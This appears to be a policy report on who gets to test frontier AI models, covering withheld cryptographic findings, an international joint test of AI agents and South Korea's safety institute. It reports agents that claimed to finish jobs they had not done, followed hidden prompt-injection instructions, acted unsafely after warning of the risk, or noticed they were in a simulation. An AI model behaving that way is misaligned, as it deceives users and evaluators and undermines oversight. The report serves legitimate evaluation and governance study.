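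Even an established evaluator cannot count on such permission. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the UK's AISI test it, although similar American organisations had access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* (The Next Web) cautions that this may have been a one-off decision rather than a policy. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026).

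### The withheld cryptographic findings

In tests of unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet users rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). Three sources make clear the order in which others learned of the weaknesses: that statement; *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), which covers the American announcement; and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

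| When | Who learned | What they learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "In recent months" | US government | The weaknesses themselves |
| By 3 December, exact date not public | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, through classified channels | That the discovery was new and valid |
| 2 December | Everyone | That AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, with no immediate and widespread threat |
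| 5 December | Everyone | That the weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards |
| Not yet | The public | Which algorithms are weak, how the companies found out, and when |

A Kenyan official with no private source of information would have learned of the problem on 2 December, when the public did. Any country can at least adopt the published standards for the remedy, post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and uses mathematics without the same weaknesses. The NSA also issued guidance on which encryption methods to find and remove, but wrote it mainly for the most sensitive American networks and their contractors.

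The official could not tell which Kenyan systems were most exposed or check that the danger was real. That makes it harder to persuade a finance ministry to fund an expensive upgrade. Countries with older equipment may also wait longer for protection. Britain's agency said that about 70% of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum encryption and that devices with automatic updates would get the improvement without their owners doing anything.

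Joining the International Network might not have helped, because Britain got its information through a cybersecurity agency with a classified link to an American partner, not through AISI.

Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so its discoverers can share the code and anyone can check that it recovers keys. Cryptographers in India could study the work as soon as those in the United States.

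### Security and exclusion

The two sets of findings are treated differently for good reason. Describing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers as well as defenders. Broken encryption is a particular problem because attackers may already have copied messages that can no longer be protected. Wider access to a hacking model also creates more places from which it can leak, and Anthropic had trouble even with the short list of users it first approved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

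Critics reply that security can become a reason to exclude. Their best example is the June order, which applied to all foreign nationals, however well they protected the model. Constantin concluded that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. Nationality does matter to security, since a foreign government might use a hacking model for its own attacks and American courts can't easily punish a leak abroad. But a rule that treats every foreigner alike gives a foreign institute no reason to improve its security, because no improvement would gain it access.

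The order also worried institutes in rich countries. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told Yoo (2026) that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked that the US government share relevant information before taking such steps again.

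The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was a precedent, as it would also have required licences to export the parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings notes that the rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African.

Security is a strong reason to withhold working attacks and the parameters of dangerous models, but a much weaker reason to withhold test results, such as how often a model lied to its evaluators. A developer can also run an outside institute's tests on its own computers, so that the parameters never leave the company. The December findings fall between these cases. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. Briefing some experts from outside the United States would let other governments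 hear from people they trust without making the attack public.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concludes instead from the Mythos 5.1 case that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. That would work best for a government whose market companies would be unwilling to lose. If Kenya passed the same law, a developer might simply stop selling there.

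### Proposals for wider access

Two groups of researchers had proposed ways to widen access before these disputes began. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looks for arrangements that would give most of the world more say in AI while meeting the leading states' security and commercial concerns. It proposes three approaches, which it calls interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance.

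All three terms are broad, but each can be applied to model testing. To align interests, a Kenyan institute could offer a developer something it needs, such as Swahili test results that the developer's staff can't produce. Brookings similarly advises African researchers to find gaps in existing evaluations and specialise in them, which it thinks could win them access. A participatory architecture could give Kenya or Brazil a seat on the body that decides what evaluators test and publish. For safety assurance, an institute could pass agreed security checks before handling a sensitive model. The checks need to come with a promise of access because, as the June order shows, an institute that passes them may still be excluded for its nationality.

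*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three options for what countries could share. The first is resources for developing AI, including compute, data, talent and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems through applications, programming interfaces or open models. The third is money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them.

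A safety team could use both money and access to models, but they are poor substitutes for each other. Money can pay local researchers to pursue their own questions and carries little direct security risk, but it can't buy permission to test an unreleased model. A team with access but no money may have nobody to study the model.

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI may be redundant if markets spread the benefits anyway, or impossible to agree on. It may also put dangerous abilities in more hands or intensify competition between developers. Leading states' strategic aims may limit it, and powerful countries may use it for coercion. The redundancy objection is fairly strong for chatbots, which people in most countries can already use, but it hardly applies to access to models for pre-deployment testing, which no developer sells to the public.

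Coercion is the more serious worry for a country that wants independent evaluators. Some supporters of sharing models want to promote economic growth and others want to help countries control their own technology, but a leading state may also share models to strengthen its alliances. It could make access conditional on following its safety rules, which might reduce risks for everyone. It could also threaten to withdraw access to win an unrelated concession. An institute that depends on one country's models would find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed that country.

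Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk forms of sharing, such as basic digital infrastructure, while governments discuss the harder ones. They suggest the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a possible venue for those talks.

### The agreement between South Korea and OpenAI

South Korea took a quicker route by negotiating directly with OpenAI, and its AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with the company in June 2026. According to Digital Today, OpenAI had already signed such memoranda with the institutes of three other high-income countries: the United States, Britain and Japan.

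The two sides agreed to share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields. They will also exchange technical information to develop evaluations that reflect the Korean language and society, and work towards a system other countries could use. This could save the Korean institute a lot of trial and error, because a developer that has tested many of its own models knows which tests are no longer informative.

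The announced terms do not include a right to test models before release, inspect parameters or see training records. They also do not settle whether the institute may publish a critical finding without OpenAI's consent. The two sides still had to agree on specific tasks and a schedule. Learning evaluation methods from the company under evaluation is also risky, because the institute may come to look for the same problems as OpenAI. It can limit this risk by designing some tests of its own and keeping them secret until it runs them.

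The memorandum built on an October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the Korean science ministry, and on two meetings in 2026 between a vice minister and senior OpenAI officials. India could probably get similar attention, since it accounted for 5.8% of Anthropic's customer base as of 2025 and the company has opened an office in Bengaluru. Kenya has less to bargain with on its own. Brookings suggests that African countries negotiate for model access within multilateral agreements, where several governments could offer their languages and markets together.

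A middle-income country that wants to do frontier safety research should ask for more than South Korea appears to have obtained. The most useful terms would specify which models the country may test, how long before release it gets them, and what it may publish. South Korea has proposed to evaluate models on behalf of other countries, and without such terms it would depend on whatever access OpenAI and other developers chose to give it.

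## Who runs the international tests and who sets their agenda

A country that can't negotiate with a developer on its own can join tests that several governments run together. It may decide what everyone tests or grade answers according to someone else's instructions.

### Degrees of participation

| Degree of participation | What the country contributes | What it gets to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
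| Supplying labour or data | Translations, recordings or workers that another institute has asked for | Very little |
| Annotating | Judgements of whether a model's answers were safe | The label on each answer, within a given guide |
| Running tests | Operation of the models, software and computers | Settings, repeats and which faults to investigate |
| Designing tests | Tasks, simulated tools and scoring rules | What counts as a failure |
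| Choosing the questions | A choice of risks, models and languages to study | What the other participants work on |
| Influencing release | Findings that can delay, change or stop a model's release | Whether the public is exposed to the risk |

A Kenyan annotator who marks one Swahili answer as harmful changes one score. If the same person writes the rule that an agent must check who is asking before it shares medical records, that rule may change every model's scores in every language. Influence usually grows from the top of the table to the bottom, but a country does not have to go through the degrees in order. For example, a government with a large market could stop a model's release even if it had never annotated an answer.

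### How the International Network works

The US government founded the International Network in November 2024 through the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement that proposed the network but did not join.

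In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from its name and made the science of measurement its main focus. The UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a way to help evaluation keep up with the technology.

The American account is more openly political. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests. NIST adds that the San Diego consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. Other members also have national interests, but few have a draft ready for the others to work from.

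UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the members published in February 2026. Most are general good practice, such as setting an objective before testing and making the work repeatable. One is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. The members' earlier multilingual exercise provided evidence for this.

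In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. They wrote it for outside organisations that test models and based it mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft guide. The document covers automated tests that others have already written, mostly tests of what a model can do. It does not cover how to build a test, how to interpret the results, attempts to break safeguards, or most of the special problems of testing agents.

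New evaluators will probably start by running existing automated tests, so the guide's choice of subject is sensible, and the members may cover the other areas later. For now, an institute can learn from the guide how to run tests but not how to design them. The guide also leaves open whether running a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice. That question matters more to an institute in Nairobi, which is likely to have less computing power, than to one in Washington.

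AISI lists three further papers by individual members. France wrote the advice on testing with few resources. Canada argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build a weapon or get round a safeguard. Singapore discusses how to test a whole AI product as well as the model inside it. Kenya wrote none of the three, and the UK led the drafting of the guide.

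### The joint exercise on AI agents

The division of labour is easier to see in the network's third joint exercise, on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest that members had run. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the British-led half of the exercise used code written by the US centre CAISI. The team was still consulting references in July 2025, so the models it tested are now old. Its main aim was to learn how to test agents, and it treats the scores as secondary.

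Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants assembled 156 English tasks, most of them from public test sets, and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also translated 132 simulated tools for each language, such as an imitation of the search function on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Because the tools were simulated, an agent could try to steal money or files without harming anyone.

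| Tasks | Situation | Safe behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 93 | The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport | The agent refuses outright |
| 38 | The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains hidden instructions to send away private data or money | The agent accepts the user's request and does not follow the hidden instructions |
| 25 | The request is harmless but unclear or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password | The agent asks for clarification or leaves out the sensitive part |

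The agents were Model A, a larger closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Models C and D judged the full record of what each agent had done, and people then labelled the same records. This time Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, because participants had worried that the verdicts influenced annotators in the previous exercise.

Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of about 23%. The best of these results was lower than the result for the worst category in the earlier chat exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison only suggests that models are less safe as agents than in conversation.

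An agent with a pass rate of 46% did not necessarily do harm in the other 54% of tasks, because it also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the 25 unclear tasks, couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in this technical failure.

As in the chat tests, incompetence could make a model look safe. On leaks of sensitive information, Model B did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team looked more closely and concluded that the models used the tools less well in Farsi and so often left harmful tasks half finished. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

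Agents did slightly better in English overall, but only because of Model A. South Korea's team compared the same tasks in English and Korean and found 50 cases that passed only in English and nine that passed only in Korean. The team also saw agents warn that a task was harmful and then carry it out.

Kenya's team recorded pass rates in Kiswahili of 51% for Model A and 20% for Model B. Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, while Model B passed none. Model B also did not refuse any of the 29 openly harmful requests involving sensitive information. Model A was safer but complied with requests to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

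The judge models were unreliable. Model C disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and Model D on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the instruction was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified it as harmless. The judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages but stricter in Mandarin.

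Some of this disagreement came from the tasks themselves. Annotators were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before a test begins. That discussion is part of test design, so an institute that joins only to annotate may miss it.

A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. In English, this happened at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. The annotators of the Hindi results pointed out that an attacker could exploit this by persuading an agent that a real system was a simulation.

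### The cybersecurity tests

The UK led the other part of the exercise, on hacking. Evaluators from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, E and F, on 119 puzzles in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle allowed ten attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. The evaluators then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

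Most of the changes tested made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and the choice between the two sets of puzzles mattered most. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate. Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their analysis but Model F in their summary, so it is safer to treat the finding as a reason to check the temperature setting for each model than as a fact about either one.

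Allowing more than one million tokens per attempt helped little. Model E reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but doubling the limit led to almost no more successes. Uncertainty about the success rate also stopped falling after about five attempts. With five attempts and a limit of one million tokens per attempt, the agent test described earlier would need at most about 30 GPU-hours instead of 150.

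That saving may not hold for stronger models, which could use more tokens to solve harder puzzles. Seah and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to try several limits on a comparable model before they set the limit.

Repeated attempts at the same puzzle often gave different results. Of the 79 easier puzzles, Model E solved 39 on some attempts but not on others, and Model F did the same on 45. The fraud and leakage tests used a single run for each model and language, so a second run might change the results of many individual tasks, even if the averages stayed close to 46% and 23%.

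Faults in the test environment were another problem. On the easier puzzles, a keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Finding them requires very little computing power, but people who understand the puzzles have to read patiently.

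### What each member contributed

| Member | Fraud and leakage | Cybersecurity | Highest degree reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Led the work, ran the main tests, wrote the annotation guides | No separate role listed | Choosing the questions |
| United Kingdom | Took part in the discussions | Led the work, ran tests, supplied the statistical method | Choosing the questions |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks with their tools, annotated Kiswahili | Helped analyse the results | Designing tests |
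| France | Contributed a test set, tried another model and another prompt for the judge | No separate role listed | Designing tests |
| South Korea | Annotated Korean, tested the effects of temperature and model size | Helped analyse the results | Designing tests |
| Australia | Annotated Mandarin, checked the English labels, proposed metrics | Ran tests | Designing tests |
| European Union | Took part in the discussions | Ran tests | Running tests |
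| Canada | Annotated Farsi, tried a guard model on the prompts | Helped analyse the results | Running tests |
| Japan | Annotated Japanese, checked the English labels | No separate role listed | Annotating |

The entries in the last column are judgements, and the top two are the least certain. Leading part of the exercise gave Singapore and the UK the most say over its questions, but all the members discussed definitions and methods. Analysing results doesn't clearly match any of the six degrees either, because it takes more skill than annotation but gives no control over what the test measures.

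Income does not explain the order well. Kenya reached a higher degree than Japan, which had helped to lead the multilingual exercise. Kenya's ten tasks were only about 6% of the 156, but its team chose how to describe the phishing and impersonation in them, and the other participants used the tasks too. Kenya therefore had influence over a small part of the test. India, by contrast, had no say in the Hindi and Telugu tests, which the members ran without it.

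Both leaders also supplied software. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, a Singaporean testing program, and the UK contributed HiBayES, its method for analysing the results. An institute that maintains the tools everyone uses has a natural claim to lead, because it knows what they can do and can change them. Writing such software takes skilled programmers and years of upkeep, but not a large computing cluster. For a middle-income country with many engineers, developing these tools may be a more realistic way to gain influence than buying chips.

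No member could use the exercise to influence a model's release. The models' names are not public, so a developer can't be embarrassed by a poor score, and its customers won't learn of it. Anonymity probably makes it easier for governments to share methods without offending a company or an ally, but it also removes the main pressure that publishing the results could put on developers.

Members with some influence over releases get it through separate arrangements with developers, as the UK's AISI does. The AISI's exclusion from the testing of Mythos 5.1 showed how weak such an arrangement can be. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and asks how to make the results useful.

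### Seats and powers in other bodies

Governments and companies have set up several other ways to take part, and most offer either more seats or more contact with developers than the International Network does.

| Body or agreement | Who has a seat | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International Network | Nine countries and the EU, with Kenya the only middle-income member | Publishes joint tests and guidance |
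| Advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* | Experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD for the 2025 edition | Comments on drafts |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Publishes scientific assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every member state | Discusses policy |
| Paris Call | Six high-income countries, ten companies and four civil-society organisations at its launch | Records voluntary commitments |

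The safety report's 2025 panel gave middle-income countries far more seats than the International Network does, with Brazil, India and Kenya all nominating members. The report's independent writers made the final decisions about the text. A nominee can point out that a chapter leaves out evidence from Africa, for instance, but can't order a test to produce that evidence. The report reviews existing research, so it can only include work that somebody has already paid for.

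The UN panel is more geographically balanced by design. The General Assembly resolution that founded it allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, which prevents the United States and China from filling the panel with their many specialists. A Senegalese member, for example, does not represent Senegal's government and cannot negotiate on its behalf.

According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the UN panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the UN's Global Dialogue gives every country a voice. He wanted governments to use the two bodies to agree on minimum requirements for frontier systems and common methods of testing those systems.

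He had made a more specific appeal the day before, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop, within a year, an international framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) says he also wanted countries exposed to the technology to have a say in decisions about it.

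This framework could give middle-income countries a say in which tests developers must pass, but so far it is only a proposal. A Secretary-General can't oblige governments to negotiate or companies to open their models. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of the year he asked for falls under his successor. Any oversight would work only if the countries with the strongest developers accepted it, and they have the most to lose from it.

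Participants in Barbados also made proposals that depend less on the great powers. They wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to set up shared regional pools of GPUs. A regional pool with a small staff of evaluators could let several countries design and run tests together before any UN framework exists. Participants also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, though Xinhua's account of the call includes no budget.

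The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) had come two weeks earlier, on 9 November. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

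All six governments at the launch represent high-income countries. More companies than governments took part, and none of the companies comes from a middle-income country. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes that others may still sign. Signing would require little of Kenya or Brazil and might put either country's evaluators in contact with three large developers.

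What they could achieve there is less clear. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA said the call lacks enforcement power. Shared alerts could still help a small country, provided the companies send them to every signatory and not only to governments they already trust.

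The International Network tests models but has only ten members, and the bodies with the most seats do no testing. Kenya is unusual among middle-income countries in having had a place in both kinds of body. It can tell the people writing an international assessment about a Kiswahili result from a joint exercise. A country with a seat only on a panel has to rely on other countries' results.

### Companies that write the standards

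Developers may soon settle many of these questions among themselves. 김 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, provisionally named SAFA, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would deal with how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. The article's headline, *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*, compares AI safety to a private league in which those who have the technology make the rules.

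A company can choose tests that its own models will pass. Less obviously, honest experts may leave out harms they rarely encounter. 김 lists cyberattacks, biological risks and the ability to work without human help as the newer subjects of frontier testing. Those dangers are serious, but a standard limited to them would not cover an agent that helps with phishing in Kiswahili, and Kenya would have no vote on whether to add a test for it.

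Okolo and Raji had made a broader version of this criticism, arguing that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice that other countries have to accept. Governments can also set standards beyond their borders. Other countries often copy EU rules, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, and critics worry that poorer countries may adopt laws that don't suit them or that they lack the means to enforce.

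The American government has also left much to the companies. In September 2026, President Trump and technology executives reached an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

One argument for involving developers in setting the agenda is their expertise. A developer usually sees a new ability before anyone outside the company does. As 김 points out, evaluators have to decide again what to test, and invent a way to measure it, each time a new danger appears. People without access to the newest models might write a standard for the previous year's dangers.

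Public bodies already depend on industry expertise. NIST says that CAISI drew on its close work with industry in the discussions that led to the International Network's consensus. Even proposals to give the UN the central role involve developers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) argues for a UN-centred system to overcome the fragmentation of AI governance. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the Chinese developer MiniMax, as well as people from Brazil and Sri Lanka.

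The reply is a good reason to consult the companies but a poor reason to let them decide. Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because their makers were held to account. Aircraft manufacturers supply much of the technical knowledge behind safety rules, but a public authority decides whether an aircraft may fly.

That arrangement works only if the authority has its own experts. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the American regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing and did not fully understand the flight-control system involved. A government that adopted SAFA's standards but had no evaluators would be in a similar position, because it couldn't tell a demanding test from an easy one.

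Kim Myuhng-joo of South Korea's AI Safety Institute told 김 that his country must quickly acquire both frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it if it wants to take part in international governance. Very few countries can afford the technology, but the ability to evaluate it does not depend entirely on having it. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, wrote ten of the tasks that eight richer members used to test AI agents.

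## How South Korea organises safety research

South Korea is trying to acquire both AI and the ability to evaluate it, though its government plans to spend several hundred times as much on the technology as on evaluation. Its research model is ecosystem-driven, with the state linking public institutes, universities, large firms and start-ups in consortia instead of relying on one laboratory. The term describes the government's usual approach rather than a specific programme.

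### Consortia and the telecoms precedent

A ministry usually sets a goal, offers money or equipment, and invites teams of companies and universities to apply. A public institute supplies technical knowledge or tests the results. The ministry may then drop some teams and give the others more support. 과학기술정보통신부's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), the science ministry's plan for using AI in research, describes Korean data as scarce and fragmented, and expertise as scattered among institutes and companies. The ministry therefore wanted these institutes and companies to work together on 12 national missions by 2035.

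The government used the same method in telecoms in the 1990s. In 1991 the state's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) and the American company Qualcomm agreed to develop CDMA, a new way for many mobile phones to share the same radio frequencies. Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other manufacturers worked with ETRI on the equipment. The government made CDMA the only national standard for digital mobile phones, so the manufacturers could count on a home market, and Korea Mobile Telecom opened a commercial network in January 1996. The manufacturers became large exporters, although they paid royalties to Qualcomm.

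Some of the organisations that worked on CDMA do similar jobs in AI today. ETRI houses the AI Safety Institute, and SK Telecom, formerly Korea Mobile Telecom, leads a team in the contest to build a national AI model. But safety research, unlike CDMA, mostly gives companies nothing to sell, so they have less reason to stay in a safety consortium unless the state pays them or the law requires tests.

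국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, has an "AI innovation ecosystem" as one of its three pillars. Its 12 areas of work include models, talent, culture and defence. None has safety in its title, though some safety work could fall under regulation or international initiatives.

"Ecosystem" can also refer to market power. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* uses "ecosystem power" to describe a country whose firms control the standards, certification systems and platforms that important industries depend on. Having many research consortia does not give South Korea that kind of control.

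### The AI Safety Institute

The institute opened in November 2024 in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. The government planned for about 30 staff at the start. Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, reports that the institute leads a consortium of some two dozen companies and academic bodies and runs a task force on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also notes that its resources are a matter of debate. The Korea Economic Institute of America published the article on behalf of a Korean government think tank, so his praise for Korean policy needs some caution.

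A consortium gives a small institute access to people it could not employ full-time, such as a chemist who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* explains that staff work with industry, universities and research institutes on indicators, standards and methods for each type of risk. Its examples of serious risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that deceive people, bypass safety mechanisms or copy themselves without permission. This is frontier safety research. The institute also builds the datasets and software for the tests.

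A developer in the consortium can help write the tests used on its own models, which creates a conflict of interest. The Korea AI Safety Institute also advises companies on international evaluations, certification and foreign regulations, according to its *AI Safety Policy*. Accountants face a similar conflict when they sell advice to a company whose books they audit. Having separate teams for advice and evaluation would reduce the problem, but that is difficult with a staff of about 30.

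The institute's other duties include collecting information on AI incidents and assessing weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure. When 정 visited in the autumn of 2026, staff demonstrated their platform for testing models and were examining cybersecurity, national security risks and the behaviour of autonomous agents (정, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*).

### Published and unpublished evaluations

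South Korea announced its first safety evaluation of a domestic model in December 2025. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. The model is multimodal (it handles more than text), and the evaluators used South Korea's own tools, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*.

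The public knew very little about most other models. In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave the models' names and the subjects of the tests but no results, ZDNet Korea reported. The institute had tested about one model every 12 days. A team of that size could run existing automated tests at that pace, but it could hardly have studied each model in depth.

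The institute changed its approach on 15 June 2026, when it published a detailed report on tests it had run with Singapore's safety institute. The tests examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks did not necessarily handle data safely, and some recognised a risk but took the unsafe action anyway. Others claimed to have finished a job when they had not used the tools it required. The report does not name the models, and neither do the International Network's joint exercises.

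The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that it would publish as much as possible from then on unless the company concerned refused, and that some models might remain anonymous at a company's request. This is an improvement, but companies whose models did badly have the most reason to refuse, so the published models could look safer on average than all the models tested. Naming the companies that refused would show whose results are missing. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the institute can test them without anyone's permission.

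People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the institute had probably kept results private because they would show how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones. The science ministry oversees ETRI, the institute's parent, and also runs the national model contest, so a bad safety result for a contestant would embarrass the ministry. An independent board with the power to publish the institute's results would help more than a promise from the current director.

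Agreements with foreign developers may give the institute more to test. It has an agreement with OpenAI and can build on the science ministry's memoranda with Google DeepMind (April 2026) and Anthropic (June 2026). Under the Anthropic memorandum, the two sides plan to assess safety and misuse in Korean and to attack autonomous agents to find their weaknesses. They will also share information about cyber threats, which may be useful even if the institute never gets early access to a model.

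### The AI Basic Act

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took full effect in January 2026. Haggard calls it the first comprehensive AI law fully in force anywhere, because the European Union had postponed its own rules for high-risk systems. The Korean law requires risk management in ten "high-impact" fields, including healthcare, hiring and nuclear operations. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with a great deal of compute. The government promised companies at least a year without fines.

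An implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, far above what Korean developers have needed so far. According to *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, the Korean start-up Upstage's Solar Open model has 102 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 72 billion operations per token for Solar Open. To reach the threshold, Upstage would have to train the model on about 1.4 quadrillion tokens, while the government's planned dataset for a frontier model has about one trillion.

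The threshold also misses some of the strongest foreign models, including Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A Korean regulator that relied only on the threshold could exempt a model because its developer trained it efficiently. Thresholds are still convenient, since a developer can estimate its compute before training starts and nobody has to agree on how to measure danger. A better rule would combine compute with results on tests of dangerous abilities, which would give the institute's evaluations a direct legal use.

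The duties for high-impact fields avoid this problem because they depend on how people use a system. A small model that ranks job applicants can do harm even if it is far from the frontier. But these duties mostly concern particular products, so they would not by themselves lead anyone to study whether a general-purpose model deceives its evaluators.

### University laboratories and promised chips

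South Korea also funds research less tied to government testing. At the Global AI Frontier Lab, which opened at New York University in 2024, Korean researchers work with the university's staff on subjects including trustworthy AI. Its first directors were the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Kyunghyun Cho. The lab lets Korean researchers work abroad on a programme that their own government helped set up, unlike a Kenyan who takes a job at a London institute.

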